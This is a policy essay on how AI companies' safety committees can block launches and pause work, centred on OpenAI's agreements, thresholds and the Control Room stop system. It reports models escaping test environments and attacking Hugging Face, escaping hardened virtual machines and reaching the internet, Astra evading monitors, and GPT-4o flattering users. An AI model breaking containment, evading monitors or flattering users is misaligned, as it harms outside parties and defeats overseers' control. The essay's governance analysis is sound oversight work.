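The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a new mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the proposal.

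The committee's own powers get weaker protection. The foundation must give the attorney general "advance notice" of any material change to them, but the memorandum sets no minimum period, so a day's notice might be enough. The memorandum also doesn't let the attorney general refuse the change. OpenAI did agree that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, so abolishing that authority would be a breach even with notice. But a change that only made the authority harder to use might not be a breach. For example, if the foundation's board required a unanimous committee vote to halt a launch, OpenAI could argue that the committee still had the authority.

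#### The same people on both sides

These arrangements depend on the foundation being willing to oppose the company, but the two boards consist mostly of the same people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, counts eleven directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The memorandum bars the committee's chair, but not its other members, from sitting on the company's board.

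If the company launched a model that the committee had halted, the foundation would have to enforce the contract against a company run by most of the foundation's own directors. It might prefer to settle quietly or amend the contract. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, and that much would depend on who its members were and on their relationship to OpenAI.

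### What the states could do about a breach

The attorneys general can act when the foundation won't. California and OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under the memorandum. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. The memorandum sets no fines, so California would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply. It could also use its general authority over charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, and could go to court if the foundation's directors neglected their duties to them.

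Some breaches would be much easier to prove than others. Launching a model that the committee had formally halted would be a plain violation. Directors who approved a launch because they wanted the revenue would also break the rule, but a state would need evidence of their reasons. A committee that never objected would not break the clause on halting releases, which allows it to halt them but does not require it to. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could still intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because its members owe a duty to the mission.

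Timing is a bigger obstacle than proof, because a state would have to act before the launch. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general quarterly, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report that its Safety and Security Committee has objected to a launch. Adding a sentence to it that requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general within a day of any objection or override would make the state a much more credible enforcer.

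California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face, not over a launch. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. That choice is understandable, since the committee's explicit power to halt concerns releases and OpenAI had not released the models involved. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders would probably matter most to a company of OpenAI's size.

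The case also bears on internal policies, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI reassured the public about its safeguards while failing to follow its own rules. If that theory succeeds, a company that advertised its committee's veto and then ignored the committee could face a similar claim, even without a contract or a special statute. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, which suggests that regular meetings do not guarantee a regulator the information it needs. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

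### Laws that give an internal body a veto

In some fields, law or regulation, rather than negotiation, makes a committee's refusal binding. The clearest case is American research on human subjects, where an institutional review board must approve any study that federal rules cover before a university or hospital can begin it. Under 45 CFR 46.112, the institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not.

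The federal government enforces its rules for research on people mainly through funding. An institution that wants federal research money must give a written assurance that it will follow the rules, and the government can suspend that assurance. In July 2001 it suspended the assurance of Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, which stopped nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The rules apply to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and parallel rules apply to studies of drugs and medical devices, so a technology company that experiments on its users with its own money usually falls outside both.

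Drug manufacturing is a closer match for a product launch. Under 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews the production records before a batch leaves the factory. If a company bypasses the unit, federal law treats the drugs as adulterated, even if nothing is wrong with them. The Food and Drug Administration can ask a court to seize the goods or shut down production, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Even a head of sales who outranks everyone in the unit cannot lawfully ship a drug it has rejected.

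China has applied a similar idea to AI. Its trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require companies as well as universities to set up an ethics committee if they do ethically sensitive research in fields such as medicine and AI. The committee can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and can later suspend or end an approved project. The authorities can punish organizations that start without the required approval. For a short list of especially sensitive work, outside experts must review the project again after the committee approves it. The list includes algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules that adapted this system specifically to AI.

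The Chinese measures apply earlier than OpenAI's agreements, covering the start of research as well as release. They also show that a legal veto does not make a committee independent. The company appoints the members, and the state decides what counts as an ethical risk, including threats to public order. A Chinese committee may be better able to stop a project that worries the government than one the government favors.

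### What carries over to AI companies

The rule for human research would apply to model launches almost word for word. Executives could decline to launch a model that the committee has approved, but they could not launch one without its approval. A company could adopt this rule in its certificate of incorporation or in a contract without new legislation. The rule would settle the question that OpenAI's "effective approval right" leaves open, because a launch would have to wait for the committee's approval.

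The penalties used in other fields are harder to copy. A university obeys its review board partly because it needs federal grants, and a drug company obeys its quality unit because it cannot legally sell an adulterated drug. American AI companies need no comparable permission to release a model. Until they do, someone has to go to court to enforce a committee's decision, and the people with the right to sue may not learn of a breach in time.

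Drug companies also have an easier judgment to make. A batch of tablets has a written specification, and a laboratory can measure whether the batch meets it. Even experts can only offer an opinion on whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and a judge would be reluctant to decide the question. This is a good reason to make the committee's approval, rather than the model's safety, the legal condition for a launch, since a court can easily check whether the committee signed.

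A law that only required AI companies to have a committee would not make the committee's decisions binding. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are experts in the subject. Such a committee would be harder to abolish than one created by a board resolution, because only the legislature could remove the requirement. But Fan and Nguyen would have the committee oversee safety audits and recommend a compliance plan to the full board, and they do not propose giving it the power to stop a launch. To make its decisions binding, legislators would have to add the rule from human research and name an official who could go to court when a company broke it.

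## Which launches should the committee be able to block?

AI companies change their products all the time, and a committee that had to approve every interface change would have little time to review a model that can break into computers. A company therefore needs triggers that determine which launches need the committee's approval. There are five main kinds, and each misses cases that another would catch.

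### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. OpenAI ties the scope of its Frontier Governance Framework to these laws. A company knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, so the committee gets early warning and there is little room for dispute over whether a model qualifies. But compute is a poor guide to ability. By April 2025, OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training. A compute threshold also would not have covered adult mode.

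A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, regardless of how much its training cost. OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence on a chatbot doesn't qualify, because it harms people gradually and one at a time. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit these criteria. In the 2026 document, OpenAI proposes to handle manipulation mainly by monitoring products after launch.

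A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be once the safeguards are in place. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point to aviation, where the American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Their example for AI is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company would translate such a limit into pairs of measurements. If a model scored above a certain level on hacking tasks, for instance, its safeguards would have to stop a certain share of attacks, and if they couldn't, development would stop. This is the best trigger in principle, because a strong model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker model with none, but nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

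Measured harm to users is a more practical trigger. For example, a company could decide in advance what share of minors its age checks may mistake for adults, and send any feature that exceeds that limit to the committee. The company wouldn't need to explain how the harm happens. But many harms appear only after people have used the product, so this trigger works best for gradual launches and changes to live products. It is useless for preventing harms that would be unacceptable even once.

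The last trigger is a change in how a company offers a model. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, to paying ChatGPT users but held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. Opening that interface later would raise the risk without changing the model. OpenAI counts a significant change in how a model is offered, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make it up), as a reason for a new review. But the change must mean that existing reports on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply, which is open to argument. For example, on September 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card, the document that reports its tests and safeguards. OpenAI described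 dots as built on existing abilities, but an always-on agent has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that stops after each answer.

A company needs several triggers for sending a launch to the committee, any one of which is enough. A capability threshold misses cases like adult mode, and a rule about user harm or new features misses cases like Astra.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

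OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

A model can also reach "Critical" in two ways. It qualifies if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

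The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have crossed the real threshold. In a biology test about fixing failed laboratory procedures, this score is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three such tests for hacking: professional-level security puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step break-ins on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the preset level on all three. It succeeded in 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

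OpenAI does not treat passing all three as proof that a model is High, partly because the simulated network lacks the active defenses of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none. When the evidence conflicts, the Safety Advisory Group can ask experts for a deep dive. The final determination reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". OpenAI decided that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the safeguards for that level.

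Interpreting test scores requires some judgment, because a model may score well after seeing the answers in training, or badly because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. But people who want to launch can use that judgment to explain away an unwelcome score. Preset levels help because the company chooses them before it knows the results. They would help more if a model that reached all of them counted as having crossed the threshold unless the committee agreed otherwise in writing.

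### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, but it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored everything it did as an agent, and paused internal work that fell short of the new security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

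The firm rating followed on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

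Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

OpenAI still had to use judgment to reach a "Critical" rating from these results. The definition requires flaws in "many" critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. The rating looks sound, since few programs are better defended than a modern browser. But a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have read the definition more narrowly.

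Whether OpenAI should have used the rating earlier is disputed. In July, after two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, several experts told Nolan (2026) that the models appeared to be Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but thought OpenAI could argue otherwise because it was unclear whether the flaws in that attack satisfied the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August, it confirmed that it had assessed one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not give a rating at that time for the other, an unreleased model that it later deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

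OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing its Critical rating. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards in advance and was improvising. OpenAI in effect replied with test results. In a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Crossing a threshold raises the standard of evidence for a launch, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence meets that standard.

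### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a harm that kills 50 or more people. Experts study a new model with its safeguards in place and estimate this risk at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. Whether the model can launch depends on how the company wrote its rule.

| Rule | Figure that counts | Compared with the limit | Result |
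|---|---|---|---|
| Use the middle of the range, measured in multiples | 1 in 10,000 | Equal | Launch |
| Use the middle of the range, as a simple average | About 1 in 2,000 | Five times too high | No launch |
| Use the top of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times too high | No launch |
| The committee must prove that the risk is too high | 1 in 100,000, the bottom | Ten times below | Launch |
| The company must prove that the risk is low enough | 1 in 1,000, the top | Ten times too high | No launch |

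The middle of a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 depends on how it is calculated. One in 10,000 is a natural midpoint for a range this wide, because it is ten times the lowest estimate and a tenth of the highest. But a simple average gives about 1 in 2,000, because the high estimate dominates. If a company's rule uses a "best estimate" without saying how to calculate it, the company leaves the decision to whoever does the calculation.

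The last two rows of the table differ only in the burden of proof, and the side that bears it usually loses when experts are unsure. If the committee has to prove that the risk is too high, it fails because the true figure could be 1 in 100,000, while a company that has to prove the risk is acceptable fails because the figure could be 1 in 1,000.

That burden should fall on the company, which has the model, the data and the staff to reduce the uncertainty. It can pay for better tests to narrow the range, or add safeguards. Without these steps, the top of the range might never fall below the limit, because a cautious expert can always imagine a worse case. If a new safeguard cut the risk to a tenth, the range would run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the launch would pass under every rule in the table.

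A limit on each model's risk also does little to limit the total risk. Ten models with independent risks of 1 in 10,000 each would together carry a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept, and argue that regulators should set it through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do so, Campos and colleagues want each company to consult the public and state its own limit. OpenAI's 2026 framework specifies a harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident), but its rules for accepting risk include no maximum probability.

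OpenAI has mostly chosen the cautious side on the burden of proof. It applied the safeguards for a High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex and tightened controls on Astra, in each case because it could not rule out the higher rating. In September it also wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

### Minor updates and rivals' releases

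Companies often release small updates, and most are harmless. OpenAI reviews an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in ability. A version derived from a model below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect such an increase. But a company may not discover an unexpected increase unless it runs the tests. Several small updates can also add up to a large change, even if none looks significant alone. In 2023, OpenAI's executives disagreed over whether GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4, needed a safety review. A better rule would put every update through the automated tests and compare it with the last version the committee reviewed, rather than the last version released.

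A rival's launch can also change what a company requires of its own launches. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's release, but it must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions when the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

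One reason for such clauses is that holding back a dangerous model may protect few people if a similar one is already on sale. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it wrote that one developer pausing while others raced ahead "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios. But each new model reaches new users and has its own weaknesses. In the worked example, if a rival's model had a risk of 1 in 1,000, an extra 1 in 10,000 would look small, and an extra 1 in 5,000 not much worse. Relaxing a safeguard because of a rival should therefore be a trigger in itself, requiring executives to get the committee's approval first.

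### Should internal deployment count?

The attack on Hugging Face involved no launch, so a committee with power only over launches would have had nothing to block. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's disclosures, recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

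OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal deployment differently. The Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do. The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that customers can use, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The framework with the weaker coverage of internal use is the one OpenAI wrote to satisfy California's law, which penalizes companies for breaking the framework they publish under it.

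Adding "internal deployment" to the list of triggers might still not have been enough, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it thought were the riskiest activities, and it did not run its monitors on those tests. A safer trigger is the first time a new model can run code or use tools in a setting from which it might reach a network, whatever the company calls the activity.

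Researchers run too many experiments for a committee to approve each one. The committee could instead approve standard conditions, such as an isolated environment with monitoring, and review only the work that departs from them. OpenAI moved some way toward this with Astra, for which it introduced what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Staff could not start using the model until it had been tested for whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists alignment testing as a safeguard for internal deployment. A committee would need to know who can waive the tests, and it should hold that power itself.

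### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and its critics argued over what its framework required for internal deployment. The dispute began on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

For a model at that level, the framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement for large-scale internal deployment. These protect against a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on February 10 that the Midas Project had complained that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken the California law that requires developers to follow their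 own frameworks, and could face millions of dollars in fines.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

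The framework's wording partly supports each side. In its table of thresholds, the column that describes the risk includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

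The critics have the better reading, because a company looking up what it must do would turn to the column of requirements. Wording aside, OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had assumed the worst about hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but it assumed the best about autonomy. It thereby avoided a requirement that it was probably not ready to meet, since it conceded in the system card that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

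No public ruling had settled the matter by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". In February, the California Attorney General's office had told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face, Johnston argued to Nolan that OpenAI's defense no longer worked because the models in that attack had clearly operated on their own for days. OpenAI has not yet published the clearer wording.

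### Who should decide what is in scope?

In the Codex dispute, OpenAI interpreted its own rule and announced the interpretation along with the product. The Safety Advisory Group, which settles unclear questions of scope, backed the company's finding on autonomy. But the group depends on OpenAI's leadership, and it can rule only on questions that reach it.

The review committee itself should decide whether a launch is in scope, so product teams would have to send it a short notice of every planned launch, update and new internal use, with a few lines on what had changed. The committee could clear most of them within a day or two and review the rest. If a rule was ambiguous, the launch would count as in scope until the committee had ruled in writing, because wrongly skipping a review could leave a dangerous model unreviewed, while an unnecessary review might delay a launch by a week.

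Calling in a launch only starts a review, but executives might still reasonably fear that a committee with control over its own scope would gradually take over the company. To limit that risk, the company could set a deadline for each scope decision and let the board overrule the committee if it began reviewing trivial changes.

The committee should also be able to stop a launch that is below every threshold, as the Delaware and California agreements allow at OpenAI. Companies write thresholds for the dangers they already know how to describe. Adult mode was below all of OpenAI's thresholds, but every member of the Expert Council thought it was dangerous. Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities, and OpenAI treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

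Such a power would make launches less predictable, and a committee could misuse it to block products that its members merely disliked. The company can limit this by changing who bears the burden of proof. It would have to show that a launch above a threshold is safe enough, but to block a launch below every threshold, the committee would have to name a specific harm, explain in writing why the existing rules missed it, and say what evidence or change would satisfy it. The committee's objection could expire after a few weeks unless the board renewed it. The Expert Council could have met that standard in January by naming the risk to minors and asking for a lower error rate in the age checks.

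## How does a pause start and end?

A pause is a temporary stop with conditions for restarting. A company can pause a planned launch, a live product, a single feature, access for one group of users, internal deployment, or training. The speed and cost of stopping vary widely among these, so a committee's charter should say which ones the committee may pause.

### Five things a company can pause

A planned launch is the easiest thing to stop, because nobody outside the company depends on the product yet. The release system can require the committee's approval before it makes the model available. The company loses revenue and perhaps some of its lead over rivals. OpenAI faced little official procedure when it put off Astra in August 2026. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. If customers will be able to download the model, the last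 chance to stop it is before launch, because nobody can recall the copies.

Pausing a live product usually means a rollback, in which the company sends users' requests to an earlier version. This works only if it has kept that version ready to run. A rollback may also break software that some customers have built around the new version. If no earlier version is safe, the company has to switch the product off.

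Stopping one feature or one group of users is often enough. The company can turn off a tool, close a feature to minors or restrict suspicious accounts. OpenAI says that a monitor can pause a single Astra task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority, and that people using ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, may then have to review the action before it continues. User review is sensible when the worry is that the model has gone beyond its instructions, because the user knows what the instructions were, but it would be useless against a user who wants to do harm. The interruptions mainly affect innocent customers, and OpenAI warned them that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

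To pause internal deployment, a company withdraws its staff's access to a model or forbids certain uses of it. Customers notice nothing, but staff lose a tool they may rely on.

Training is the most expensive activity to stop. Engineers can save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, and resume from it later. But in the meantime expensive chips sit idle or go to other projects, and every later step is delayed. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems in summer 2026 had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring it added uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

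### How OpenAI stops a research job

According to OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), the company's system for stopping models during research tracks every job that runs a model to produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers reinforcement learning but probably matters less for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model takes no actions.

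凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI pauses a job. Separate monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the problem is. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks it if not. The 35-second delay occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which takes time to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

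If Control Room breaks down, or if someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this "failing closed", and it matters here because a model skilled at hacking might otherwise escape control by attacking the off switch. OpenAI has extended this protection to all its frontier research and is adding other research. It uses different tools to take down live products.

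The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and on-call staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, so about an hour could pass before anyone orders a stop. Automatic stops avoid this delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that a training job halts by itself if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI has reason to prefer automatic stops, since *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier case in which an alert did not lead to the expected stop.

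### What a pause rule has to settle

A committee with a pause switch needs a rule for using it. The rule must specify who may call a pause, what evidence is required, how quickly the pause takes effect, how long it lasts, what happens if nobody makes a decision, and what the company must show before it restarts.

Longer pauses should require more people to agree. A company might let any committee member or on-call safety engineer order a three-day pause, require a majority of the committee to extend it to a month, and have the board review anything longer. Longer pauses can also require more evidence. One credible report is enough for three days, because a short pause is meant to find out whether the report is right. For a month, the committee should have to write down what harm it expects and why.

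The faster the harm spreads, the faster a pause must take effect. A model that may be breaking into another company's servers needs to be stopped within minutes, and a chatbot that gives bad advice to millions of people within hours. A planned launch needs no emergency procedure as long as the company cannot release the product without approval.

If a pause ends on a fixed date, the product team can wait it out without fixing anything. If it ends only when the committee is satisfied, it may never end. A pause can instead require the company to meet a stated condition and the committee to review progress on a stated date. If the committee misses that date, the pause should continue and the matter go to the board. But an objection to a launch below every threshold should lapse unless the board renews it.

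Before restarting, the company should show that it has found and fixed the cause, and that people who did not build the fix have tried to defeat it. It should also restart in stages where it can. A committee that writes these conditions on the first day of a pause will find them easier to enforce than one that starts negotiating in the fourth week, when the delay has become expensive.

### Off until approved, or on until stopped

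While the committee is deliberating, the company can either hold the launch until the committee approves it or go ahead unless the committee stops it.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets drug trials start by default, but not drug sales. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, the company must wait for approval, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people, and doctors monitor them, while a drug on the market can reach anyone. Once the agency imposes a hold, the default reverses, and the trial may not proceed until the agency allows it.

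AI companies could copy this almost exactly. A trial of a new feature with a few thousand users could go ahead unless the committee objected within, say, ten days. A general launch would wait for approval, and so would anything the committee had paused.

Whether a committee's silence counts as approval or refusal also affects how people behave. If it counts as approval, a product team gains by sending the committee a thousand pages on the last permitted day. If it counts as refusal, the team has every reason to give clear answers early, but the committee can kill a product by never deciding, and nobody has to take responsibility. Setting a deadline after which the board takes over the case, while the model stays off, would mostly solve this.

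OpenAI currently applies a stricter default to its research than to its launches. Control Room refuses a job if it cannot confirm that the job has permission, and OpenAI did not let its staff use Astra until the model had passed alignment tests. Yet the chief executive may launch a model before the Safety Advisory Group has given its opinion. Because a launch affects outsiders by design and a research job affects them only if something goes wrong, the stakes would justify a stricter default for launches than for research, or at least the same default for both.

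### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

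OpenAI explained a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, why it had not caught the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the model based on the test results and the users' response, and later described this as the wrong decision.

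The company then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block one. If necessary, it would block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. This is a low standard of evidence for a pause, but it is the right one for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because delaying an update for a week does so little harm.

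OpenAI did not say who would weigh the testers' unease against the quantitative results, the decision that had gone wrong. Its account attributes both the launch and the rollback to "we". Altman announced the rollback on X, but he may not have ordered it.

### OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a much larger pause. OpenAI immediately stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for launch, and held back its largest planned run for longer. That run restarted on August 28, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. Astra launched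 on September 3, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. A breach outside the company started this pause, not the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting work on "Critical" models, which was meant to prevent such accidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had said by July 30 that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company first assessed Astra as possibly Critical on August 7.

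OpenAI's two main accounts do not name anyone who ordered the pause or approved the restart. The company's staff wrote the restart requirements during the pause, when everyone involved could see how burdensome each one would be.

Going through the jobs one by one was good practice because it let safe work resume without waiting for the riskiest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that many jobs involving Astra or hacking were still waiting to meet the tougher security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, which minimized delays to the work meant to end the pause.

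The new requirements did not hold for long. In September OpenAI again delayed training of its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes training environments with no internet connection and a large effort to break out of them using the company's own strongest models. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI had also attacked its own environments during the summer pause, before the September delay, so passing such a test once is weak evidence that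 a restart is safe. The test should be repeated whenever the models get better at breaking out.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI moved slightly in that direction in late September, when it called safety cases for training "an aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. If OpenAI made an approved safety case a firm condition, no training run could go ahead until someone had signed the argument for it, and outsiders could at least ask who had signed.

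### Anthropic's broken promise and its later pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, which required the board's approval.

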